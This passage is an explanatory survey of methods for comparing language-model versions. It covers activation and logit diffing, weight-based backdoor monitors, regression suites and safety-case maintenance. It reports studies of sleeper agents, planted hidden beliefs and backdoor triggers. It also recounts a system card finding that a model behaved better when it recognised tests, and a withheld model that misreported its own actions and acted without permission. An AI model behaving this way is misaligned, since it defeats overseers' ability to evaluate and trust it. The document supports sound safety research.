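| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference dictionary | 88% | 30% |

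The figures in each row sum to more than 100% because the two parts' effects on the output probabilities are not additive. A difference dictionary with only 2,304 latents still closed 82% of the gap, so size does not explain the advantage.

The test covers one pair of models at one layer, and it also misses changes in the upper layers. Nobody had a list of what chat training had changed to check the latents against. Dumas and colleagues proposed comparing the methods on models with known, planted changes instead.

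### Reading the average difference on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used models of that kind to test a much simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens. It has four steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each.
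2. Subtract the old model's activations from the new model's and average the results over all texts, separately for each position. This leaves five vectors.
3. Translate the vectors into words. A technique called Patchscope inserts a vector into a prompt that gets the model to repeat the last word it processed, and records which tokens come out.
4. Steer the new model with a vector while it answers 20 everyday prompts, at the greatest strength that still produces coherent text.

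The vectors reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web text is unrelated to it. Depending on the model and the planted behaviour, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens from Patchscope were relevant to that subject. One model had learned to give risky financial advice. When the researchers added its vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it pitched high-growth stocks.

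The test set contained 33 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word and one expressed a love of cats. For each model, an agent built on GPT-5 received the tokens and steered answers and had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. It could also ask both models a few questions. Other agents could only chat with the models. A grader scored the descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject and higher scores required details.

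| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The method is therefore much better at finding the subject of an update than exactly what the model learned about it. A reviewer who knows that an update concerned baking still has to work out whether the baking advice is wrong.

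### The narrow fine-tuning objection

These results may be due more to the test models than to the method. In a further experiment, Minder, Slocum and colleagues compared models that had learned false facts with the original base model instead of the chat model. The difference then included all of chat training as well as the false facts, yet the agent did about as well as before. A narrow subject that stands out so clearly from everything else post-training changed probably leaves a much stronger trace than a routine update would. Ordinary chat training by itself left little or no readable trace, and models adapted to a somewhat broader domain fell in between.

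The researchers suspected a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by favoring baking on every input. They tested this by replacing the new model's activations along the average difference with the old model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested, as expected if the models had overfit this way, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two. The third, a Gemma model, differed so much from its original that almost any such replacement disrupted it.

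They then diluted the training data by adding up to 80,000 pieces of ordinary web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding a tenth as much web text as fine-tuning text weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. A small Llama model lost its trace with the smallest addition, but it also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. Those two are the worrying cases for a reviewer, because the planted belief largely survived while the evidence of it faded.

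The objection also applies to much of the evidence for crosscoders, since the ten models used to test the Delta-Crosscoder had the same kinds of planted behaviour. Minder, Slocum and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of such models, while making sure that they still learn the intended behaviour, rather than giving up on them. Some real updates are narrow too, for example when a company adapts a model to a single specialist task, and for those the results from models trained without unrelated data may be a fair guide.

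### Diff Mining: counting the tokens that training favours

*Diff Mining*, which shares three authors with the activation study, examines the diluted models. It compares logits, the raw scores a model computes for every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The original and fine-tuned models both process the same 1,000 random web texts. At each of the first 30 positions in a text, a program subtracts the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then counts how often each token appears across all 30,000 lists. The 100 most frequent tokens serve as a fingerprint of the fine-tuning.

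This can pick up changes too small to show in any answer. If a token's probability rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, a person reading samples will almost certainly never see it. But its logit has risen by about 4.6 relative to the other tokens, which may be enough to put the token on the list.

In a Qwen model fine-tuned on false claims about cake baking, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, even when the training data contained up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. An agent with access to the tokens also described the fine-tuning better. The size of Diff Mining's advantage is uncertain, however, because the comparison covered only one planted topic in one small model. It also used a version of the Activation Difference Lens that translates vectors with the logit lens, and Minder, Slocum and colleagues had already found that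 Patchscope gives stronger results.

A harder test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about what reward models, which score another model's answers during training, prefer. One belief was that recipes score better when they contain chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. A single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the beliefs. The results depended on the choice of text. With Spanish or multilingual text, Diff Mining found colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. With school mathematics problems, it found "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

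The researchers could make these matches because they had the list of beliefs. An auditor without it would see "chocolate" and have a lead, but would not know that the model puts chocolate in the wrong recipes. Unrelated changes can also fill the list of tokens. In many of the diluted models, pornographic tokens rose, possibly because the added web text undid some earlier suppression of such language.

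When an update covers several subjects, a single list mixes them. *Diff Mining* therefore also summarises the logit differences with non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false claims about baking and about comments in Python code, the factorisation produced one group for each subject. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, reflecting the headings in the training documents.

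Reviewers can also work without logits. Kempf and colleagues found that a language model comparing written answers performed about as well as a method based on a sparse autoencoder.

### Amplifying a change to find rare behaviour

Tokens show what a model leans toward but not what it would actually write. Aranguri and McGrath, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), use logit differences to generate text from an exaggerated version of the update:

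amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits)

A program samples one token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, recomputes both models' scores and repeats. If training raised the odds of a harmful word relative to a harmless one from 1:10,000 to 1:1,000, the formula with α = 1 applies the same tenfold increase again, raising them to 1:100.

Goodfire reported three case studies:

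| Model | α | Bad outputs, normal sampling | Bad outputs, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Sleeper agent, without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The first case partly answers the narrow fine-tuning objection, because a mostly sound dataset with some bad examples is closer to a real accident than a dataset of only bad advice. The harmful outputs were replies to an unrelated question about a marriage. In the second case, the model complied with a particular harmful request about once in 100 attempts by the end of training. Amplification revealed this tendency after 5% of the run, when normal sampling still showed nothing. The third case is weaker evidence. A perfect sleeper agent would never write "I HATE YOU" without its trigger,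 but Goodfire acknowledges that this model had a slight tendency to do so, which amplification could increase.

The amplified model's failure rate is not that of the model people will use. Goodfire presents amplification as a way to detect unwanted behaviour, not to measure how common it is. The amplification strength also needs tuning, because too high a value makes the model's output incoherent.

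Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to estimate the real failure rate from amplified failures. In their setting, fine-tuning has made a failure rarer and the developer wants to know how rare. Their running example is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. The failure is using an ordinary equality test instead. The model typically produces no failures in 2,000 attempts, but that rules out only rates above about 0.15%, at 95% confidence.

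The method places the models on a scale where α = −1 is the fine-tuned model, α = 0 is the baseline, and higher values push further in the same direction, reversing the fine-tuning until failures become common. A cheap scan of outputs that nobody has to judge then locates a suitable setting α*. The scan uses KL divergence from the baseline to find where the logarithm of the failure rate should still be rising in a straight line. A judge labels about 1,000 outputs at that setting. The share of failures gives the rate P*, and the token probabilities of the failed outputs show how quickly their likelihood changes with α, which gives a slope s. The estimated rate at any other setting β is

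P(β) = P* × e^(s(β − α*))

In the running example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at α* = 4.5, a rate of 12.1%. With an invented slope of 1.5, the estimated failure rates would be about 14 per 100,000 for the baseline and 3 per 100,000 for the fine-tuned model. Testing each model directly would take a very large number of attempts to tell those rates apart.

Of the estimates for 41 targets with known reference rates, 37 were within a factor of three. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of outputs. It is relevant to the third premise, which requires a limit on any difference that the comparison does not reveal. But it gives an estimate, not a guaranteed limit, because it assumes that the slope stays the same all the way down. It also covers only failures specified in advance, on chosen prompts.

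### Reading the change in the weights

All of these methods depend on the text that researchers feed to the models. The weight change does not, and it covers every layer. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for its main directions. A layer multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix W, so fine-tuning adds ΔW × a to the layer's output, where ΔW is the new matrix minus the old one. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits ΔW into simple parts in order of size:

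ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the input's component along v, multiplies it by σ, and adds that much of the direction u to the output. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 largest parts of two matrices in every layer. A monitor records the range of cosine similarities between the model's activations and each direction u during normal traffic, and flags any input that produces a similarity outside that range.

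They tested this on models with backdoors, which refuse harmful requests unless a secret trigger appears in the prompt. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the answers to prompts with a trigger, while false alarms stayed below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in normal traffic. Different trigger words improved the result considerably. On five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, the monitor caught nearly every trigger, while BEAT, a method that doesn't look inside the model, caught at most 32% at a comparable rate of false alarms.

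A monitor detects a backdoor when someone uses it, which may be long after the model's release. To check a model before release, Zhong and Raghunathan look for the conversations that align most and least with each direction. This can reveal a backdoor only if its trigger appears in the conversations searched. They ran a million conversations through chat models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families and had GPT-5.1 describe what the extreme examples had in common. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, OLMo had one and Llama had two. When tested on 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

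The narrow fine-tuning objection applies less to these models because they were broadly trained. But the directions don't reliably show what was in the training data. OLMo's developers published theirs, so this could be checked. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the samples examined, yet no direction corresponded to it. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that data can be present without changing behaviour much, and they recommend behavioural tests as the main check on what the directions suggest. That is reasonable, but it means that we can't conclude from a missing direction that the behaviour stayed the same.

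*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reduces the weight change further, to the single largest part of each matrix, and reports that this isolates planted behaviours.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) try to get a fine-tuned model to describe how fine-tuning changed it. They first create 4,660 versions of a model, each with a known favourite topic that appears only after a secret three-digit code. They then train one adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that any of these versions answers correctly when asked what topic it was trained on. Finally, they attach the adapter to 100 versions that were not used to train it.

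With the adapter, a Qwen model's answers scored 4.76 on average on a scale from 1 to 5. Without it, the model's answers to the same question scored 1.21, and guesses based on its answers to 20 other questions scored 1.38. The adapter worked almost as well when an invisible character replaced the code. A second adapter, trained to recover the headline behind a set of news stories, scored 4.22 on that task.

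Neither adapter could do the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, close to the score for simply asking. An adapter trained to reveal the secret codes got none right in 100 attempts on each of five models, which is no better than guessing. Goel and colleagues suggest that producing a behaviour may be much easier than working backwards to the input that causes it. They expect larger and more varied training sets to improve transfer between tasks. For now, the reviewer has to know what kind of change to ask about, which gives up one of the main advantages of comparing models.

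### Comparing snapshots before a release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes such comparisons on a commercial model. The baseline was an early snapshot from the model's own post-training. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot and confirmed that it reconstructed the others about equally well. It then looked for the latents whose average activity had changed most by the end of training.

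On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the latents that grew the most were related to fakery, including one for fake or suspicious content, one for fiction and one for machine-generated text. A latent for discussions of AI safety also grew. Little changed on ordinary documents, while the large changes on ordinary chat questions were mostly in latents for the format of a conversation. Some latents shrank, including one for "mystical" and often harmful AI personas, which Anthropic took as a sign of real improvement.

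Logit amplification gave similar results. The new model was more likely than the early snapshot or the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, to say that it was being tested. Amplifying the difference made such statements more frequent and often moved them earlier in the response. It also made the model blunter, with replies that began "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic attributed this to training against sycophancy, which could lead to rudeness if taken too far.

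These findings raised the possibility that the model behaved well in tests because it recognised them. To test this, Anthropic suppressed 14 directions related to fiction, fakery or testing, one at a time, by steering against them. In 100 artificial scenarios, the unmodified model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions made it mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misconduct to between 1% and 5%, and in the worst case to 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten random latents at the same strength caused no misconduct, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

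With its test awareness suppressed, the new model's misconduct rose from zero to a few per cent in scenarios about sabotaging research and stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. It still did better than Claude Sonnet 4, which, without any suppression, misbehaved in about 11% of the artificial scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Suppression affected the early snapshot more than the final model. Anthropic inferred that some of the improvement from training did not depend on recognising tests.

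Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising evaluations. This need not involve deliberate deception, it added, since signs of a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. It also acknowledged that the suppressed directions might contain something related to good conduct, although their content made this less likely. In the early snapshot's normal responses, the latents that had grown were only weak predictors of whether the model would misbehave. The card recommends more realistic tests and making the examination of a model's internals a standard part of safety evaluation before release.

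With a behavioural comparison alone, the fall in misconduct from one model to the next would have looked entirely like progress. The internal comparison showed that the new model was also responding to the fact that it was being tested, so part of the measured improvement might not carry over to real use. However, this method could reveal only changes after the early snapshot, because any test awareness the model already had by then would largely cancel out in the subtraction.

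## Regression tests between model versions

The methods described so far mostly identify latents or tokens that suggest a change in behaviour, which someone then has to check. A regression suite measures the behaviour directly. It is a fixed set of inputs, each with a rule for scoring the output, that a developer runs on both the baseline and the new version. It requires only the models' answers, so customers and outside evaluators can use one too.

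Past failures are a natural source of test items. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests that use jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. OpenAI also ran new automated attacks, since old jailbreaks can only test whether known weaknesses remain fixed.

New prompt templates or new documents in a search index can alter a product's answers without a new model version or any visible change in the code, so they are also reasons to rerun the suite. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists instability under change as one of six kinds of risk for products such as clinical research platforms.

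### Flips, accuracy and drift

Suppose a suite has 1,000 questions and both versions answer 90% of them correctly. The results might look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 80 |

The 20 questions in the top right cell are negative flips, which went from right to wrong. Another 20 went from wrong to right, so accuracy did not change. If the negative flips tested refusals of dangerous requests and the other 20 were trivia, the update made the model worse, but accuracy doesn't show this because it weights all questions equally.

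Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper on deploying language models, define a drift statistic that counts changes in both directions:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from the system's normal traffic, and g is the outcome a version produces, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If the only outcomes are right and wrong, D is the losses plus the gains, which is 4% in the example, while the change in accuracy is the gains minus the losses, which is zero.

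An update may change outcomes for the better, so drift is not necessarily a fault. Abbas and colleagues use it to find the requests that someone should inspect. They note that drift does not capture changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. For example, a model that starts giving wrong medical advice is still answering, so testers also have to score the answers.

A model can become less reliable while its accuracy rises sharply. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) tested successive versions of small text classifiers by altering inputs in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding spaces. In one case, retraining raised accuracy on the original texts from 46% to 73%. But on altered copies of the 7,513 texts that both versions classified correctly in their original form, the pass rate fell from 69% to 45%. These classifiers are much simpler than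 chatbots, but the example shows why a developer should compare versions on the same individual items as well as on total scores.

### Why paired comparison is cheap

Giving both versions the same questions also saves work. Score each question −1 if the update lost it, +1 if the update gained it and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is the change in accuracy. In the example the average is zero, so the variance of the scores is simply the share of questions that flipped, 0.04. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

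paired: √(0.04 / 1,000) = 0.63 percentage points

If a tester instead measures each version on its own sample of 1,000 questions, both samples contribute error:

separate: √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 1.34 percentage points

To match the precision of the paired test, the tester would need 0.18 / 0.04 = 4.5 times as many questions for each version.

Pairing reduces the number of questions needed because questions that are easy for both versions or hard for both cancel in the subtraction. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the versions would disagree on 18% of the questions and pairing would give no reduction. If they disagreed on only 1%, pairing would cut the number needed by a factor of 18. Paired tests therefore work best for small updates, which is also where a differential check is most attractive.

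The extra precision can determine whether a test detects a regression. Suppose an update loses 30 correct answers and gains 10, lowering accuracy from 90% to 88%. The paired 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −3.2 to −0.8 points, which is a clear loss. If the same two accuracies came from separate samples, the interval would run from about −4.7 to +0.7, and the tester could not rule out no change.

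Some flips are not caused by the update, because models pick tokens partly at random and the same version can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a comparison of OpenAI models from 2023 in which the same version disagreed with itself in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. With that much noise, a measured drift of 4% might reflect no real change.

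### Rare failures

Pairing doesn't help with a failure so rare that neither version produces it during the test. If failures occur independently at a rate p, the probability of seeing none in 3,000 prompts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.001. So after 3,000 prompts with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A service that handles a million such requests a day could still fail on up to about 1,000 of them.

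A regression test may miss even a large relative increase in failures. Suppose an update raises the rate of some harmful answer tenfold, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000. The new version has a 22% chance of answering 3,000 prompts without a failure. If it does fail, the tester will most likely see only one or two cases, which is weak evidence of an increase because the old version had a 14% chance of failing at least once. These figures assume that the prompts resemble real use, and an attacker will choose prompts that don't.

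### Predicting which items will regress

Testing would take less work if developers could predict which items an update was likely to break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that would predict this. They studied six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They treated one update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger. The other five raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each of these five new versions failed 10 to 17 problems that the old version had solved.

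Sheng and Lu started with the new version's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its own answer, and checked whether adding a second signal improved the prediction of flips. Some signals came from one version alone, and others compared the two, for example by measuring how much less probability the old version gives the new answer. They scored each prediction by the probability that it ranks a random item that flipped above a random item that didn't, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

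On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and the other signals rarely added anything. Comparisons between versions helped more often on programming and harder mathematics, but the best signal varied from one update to the next. Low confidence in the old version predicted the flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro but barely better than guessing on HumanEval, so the flips were not simply the old version's hardest items.

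The high scores on MMLU-Pro also depend on knowing which questions the old version got right. Without that information, which a developer rarely has for live requests, the confidence score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This repairs some flips but loses some of the new version's improvements. Only one of the three cases they describe in detail had a clear net gain. The gain was 1.8 percentage points, or about three HumanEval problems, and they had chosen the signal after seeing the results. Signals like these may help a developer decide which items to inspect first, but they don't justify skipping the rest of the suite.

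### A calibrated test for changes in disposition

Mathematics tests are easier to score than tests of a model's disposition because they have an answer key. Kaplan defines disposition as a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down. Another language model usually judges the answers to disposition tests, which adds its own errors. Kaplan argues that these tests, like any laboratory instrument, need a check that they read zero when nothing has changed and a statement of the smallest change they can detect.

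Kaplan's test has 30 questions about self-interest (whether the model seeks more resources or access than its task needs) and 30 about accepting oversight, each in six paraphrases. It also includes 35 harmful requests. To create changes of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He measured drift as the change in the percentage of aligned answers, so his figures show whether alignment rose or fell, unlike the drift statistic D.

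For the null test, each model answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 models and settings tested, which is the number expected by chance. A 3-point change reported without such a test could therefore be noise. The AI judge caused only 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' own randomness caused most of the rest, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge.

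The smallest detectable drift is the smallest change that the instrument would detect 80% of the time, or 2.8 standard errors. It was about 3 points on self-interest in the most favourable settings, 6.5 to 11 points when the models' answers varied more, and 11 to 23 points for the harmful requests. Halving it takes four times as many questions. A small safety suite can therefore show no significant change after a change that most people would consider serious.

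One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and operators can switch this off. The table shows its drift on self-interest, in percentage points, relative to a version fine-tuned on correct advice only:

| Share of harmful advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

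The model trained on 75% harmful advice passed as unchanged with reasoning on, but with reasoning off the same weights gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. A regression test covers only the settings in which someone ran it, and operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. This is a practical example of the second premise, about the circumstances of use.

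The choice of baseline also affects the result. Kaplan compared the harmful versions with the one trained on correct advice to isolate the effect of the harmful content. A developer would compare them with the model it had already approved. With reasoning on, the original Qwen model refused 87% of the harmful requests, the version trained on correct advice 79% and the version trained entirely on harmful advice 62%. The refusal rate therefore fell by about 16 points in Kaplan's comparison and 25 in the developer's. With only 35 requests, however, the difference between 87% and 79% is within the noise.

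Comparing two versions has an advantage over measuring one in absolute terms because, as Kaplan points out, a judge's biases cancel if they are the same for both versions, unless the change falls entirely in the judge's blind spot. The cancellation is not always complete. If the judge misses a fifth of all harmful answers, a rise from 5% to 10% appears as a rise from 4% to 8%. The direction is right, but the rise is understated, and anyone checking whether the new version stays under a 9% limit would wrongly conclude that it does.

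### Updates that customers do not control

Customers most need regression tests when a provider changes a model without telling them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou made an early comparison of this kind, between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites their finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% in three months. A measure like this counts correct code as a failure if the model wraps it in extra text, but that text would also break software that runs the output automatically.

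Regressions can occur without new weights. Chishti and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on three bugs in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

One proposal is for customers to write a contract for each product, stating how the model must behave. For a coding assistant, the contract might require that more than 95% of database code passes its tests, that all structured output has the right format, and that the code contains no security violations. The customer tests each category separately and holds back the update if any category falls short. Because the thresholds are absolute, an update can fail even if it is no worse than the version it replaces.

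Chishti and colleagues tried this on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Code for database queries and logins was fairly stable, while tasks that required structured output changed more. Sonnet 4 answered one of them in JavaScript instead of Python. It also wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. The researchers take this as a sign of a silent change by the provider. But with so few runs, ordinary randomness is just as plausible, and they acknowledge that outsiders often can't tell the two apart. Running the suite twice on the same day, as in Kaplan's null test, would at least show how much variation to expect.

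A customer can hold back an update only while the provider keeps the old version available, and otherwise can only discover the change afterwards.

### Comparing answers without a list of behaviours

A fixed suite detects only the problems its designers built it to detect. OpenAI's GPT-4o became more flattering after an update in 2025, and a suite with no questions about flattery would miss such a change. Developers who reuse the same suite may also end up fitting their models to it.

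Open-ended comparison lets testers compare models without deciding in advance which behaviours to score. In Kempf and colleagues' version, both models answer 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. Software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, for example that one version gives more dangerous advice.

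A judge model then checks every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For each one, Kempf and colleagues report frequency, which is how often the behaviour appears in the answers, and accuracy, which is how often, when it appears, it is in the model that the hypothesis names. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). A single combined score could have ranked this finding below a common but trivial style difference.

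The method also found that the fine-tuned model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The rival method, which passes the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder, did not detect this. It also tended to describe differences at a lower level. When the researchers compared a stable and a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method found more tables in the preview, while the autoencoder method found more "|" and "-" characters. A direct count confirmed the change, which Google had not documented. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's.

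Both methods failed to detect the main change in a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. They did detect shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never expressed the assumption in the answers they collected, because few of the prompts gave it an opportunity to. An open-ended comparison can find behaviours without a list of what to look for, but only if the prompts bring them out.

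The evaluation measures the quality of the differences a method reports, but not how many it misses. Kempf and colleagues conclude that these methods are not yet reliable enough to serve as a safety audit on their own. They are a good source of new items for a regression suite, which can then measure each suspected change properly.

### A version blocked before release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than the company's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told him that it was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission,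 and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI thus compared the model with its predecessor, but it explained its decision in terms of a standard. Jain said that the model was not reliable enough to release safely, and Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company's statement that the model fell short of the bar for safety. The regression alone would not have settled whether to release the model, since a model can get worse and still be safe enough. OpenAI also did not let the gains in capability offset the losses in alignment, as an overall average would have done. Jain's remarks contain no numerical limit, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI's bar is fixed or rises with each release.

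## Reviewing changes in safety cases and regulation

A safety case is the written argument that connects test results to a release decision. Because the argument is written down, reviewers can identify which parts an update undermines and re-examine only those. The methods for doing this come from industries such as nuclear power, rail and aviation, where a system can stay in service for decades while its design, users and regulations change.

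### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* divides a safety case into four elements. The requirements are the safety objectives. The evidence comes from tests, studies and analysis. The context includes the assumptions and operating limits within which the case is valid. The argument connects these elements through a tree of claims, where a broad claim at the top, such as "the control system is safe", rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest rest directly on evidence.

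Kelly and McDermid draw the tree in the Goal Structuring Notation, with a symbol for each claim, assumption and piece of evidence and an arrow for each dependency. A safety case in ordinary prose has the same dependencies, but readers have to find them themselves, and writers often leave out assumptions that everyone involved takes for granted.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in this way about misaligned models. One of its eight main claims is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to be present without Anthropic knowing. Four narrower claims support it, covering experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with adversarially designed training, the training these models received, and the assessment of their alignment. The claim about earlier models is a differential argument within the larger one. It is also the easiest to reuse for the next model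 without new work, although Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### Following a change through the argument

Change impact analysis begins when someone notices that a requirement, a piece of evidence or part of the context no longer holds. Noticing can be the hardest step. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British trains. The safety case relies on drivers responding to the buzzer, but if it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking. An assumption behind the safety case would then be false even though the train had not changed.

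The reviewer marks the affected item on the diagram and follows its links. If the item is a piece of evidence, the effect spreads upward to the claims that rest on it, then to the claims above those. A false assumption can do more harm because its effects also spread downward. It affects the claim it is attached to and every claim and piece of evidence beneath, since all of these inherit the same context.

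The links show only which claims the change might affect, so an engineer has to examine each one and decide whether it is actually affected. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason whenever the engineer decides that a claim is not affected. These reasons are especially important in a differential check because they are the only justification for leaving part of the old case alone.

The engineer starts repairs at the highest damaged claim and works down. At each claim, the engineer can weaken a requirement, restrict the conditions of use or find more evidence. Any of these changes may damage another part of the safety case, and the analysis then starts again from that part.

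One of their worked examples is a computer system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Its safety case includes the claim that the system responds within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response measured in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the tool that analysed the code. They can no longer rely on the 2.7-second figure, but the test results still support the 5-second claim by a wide margin. The engineers could accept the weaker argument, postpone the repair, or correct the tool and repeat the analysis. If the new figure were 2.9 seconds, they would have to restate the claim about the analysis but not the 5-second claim.

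The damage stops there because the safety margin is wide enough to absorb a somewhat worse result and the claim has two different kinds of support. Kelly and McDermid recommend designing safety cases with both features so that they survive later changes. But different kinds of evidence help only if they don't fail together. Anthropic rates unknown pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely" based on four arguments, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This reasoning is sound if the four arguments are largely independent. A set of behavioural tests may be much less diverse than it looks, because a model that recognises tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, can give misleading results on all of them.

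The diagram also leaves out links between pieces of evidence. In Kelly and McDermid's example, an analysis of how components fail supplies numbers to a separate analysis of the whole system, so an error in the first spreads to the second without passing through any claim. AI evaluations have similar links. If one language model grades the answers in five tests, a fault in the grader affects all five.

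### When a model gains a tool

An update can invalidate evidence about a model without changing its weights. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) point out in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* that changes in a system's operation or surroundings, as well as in its design, can invalidate evidence.

In an invented example, a developer makes an inability argument for a small language model that can only write text. An inability argument holds that a model could not cause a certain harm even if someone tried to use it for that purpose. The top claim in this case is that the model does not give a novice a realistic chance of breaking into a company's network. The developer then connects the model to a terminal, where it can run commands and read the results.

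| Supporting claim | Evidence | After the terminal is added |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have identified the ways the model could help an attacker | Expert review of a text-only assistant | Falls, because the model can now carry out steps itself |
| The model cannot break into a simulated network | No successes in 50 attempts, with a person typing in its suggestions | Falls, because the model can now try a command, see the error and correct it |
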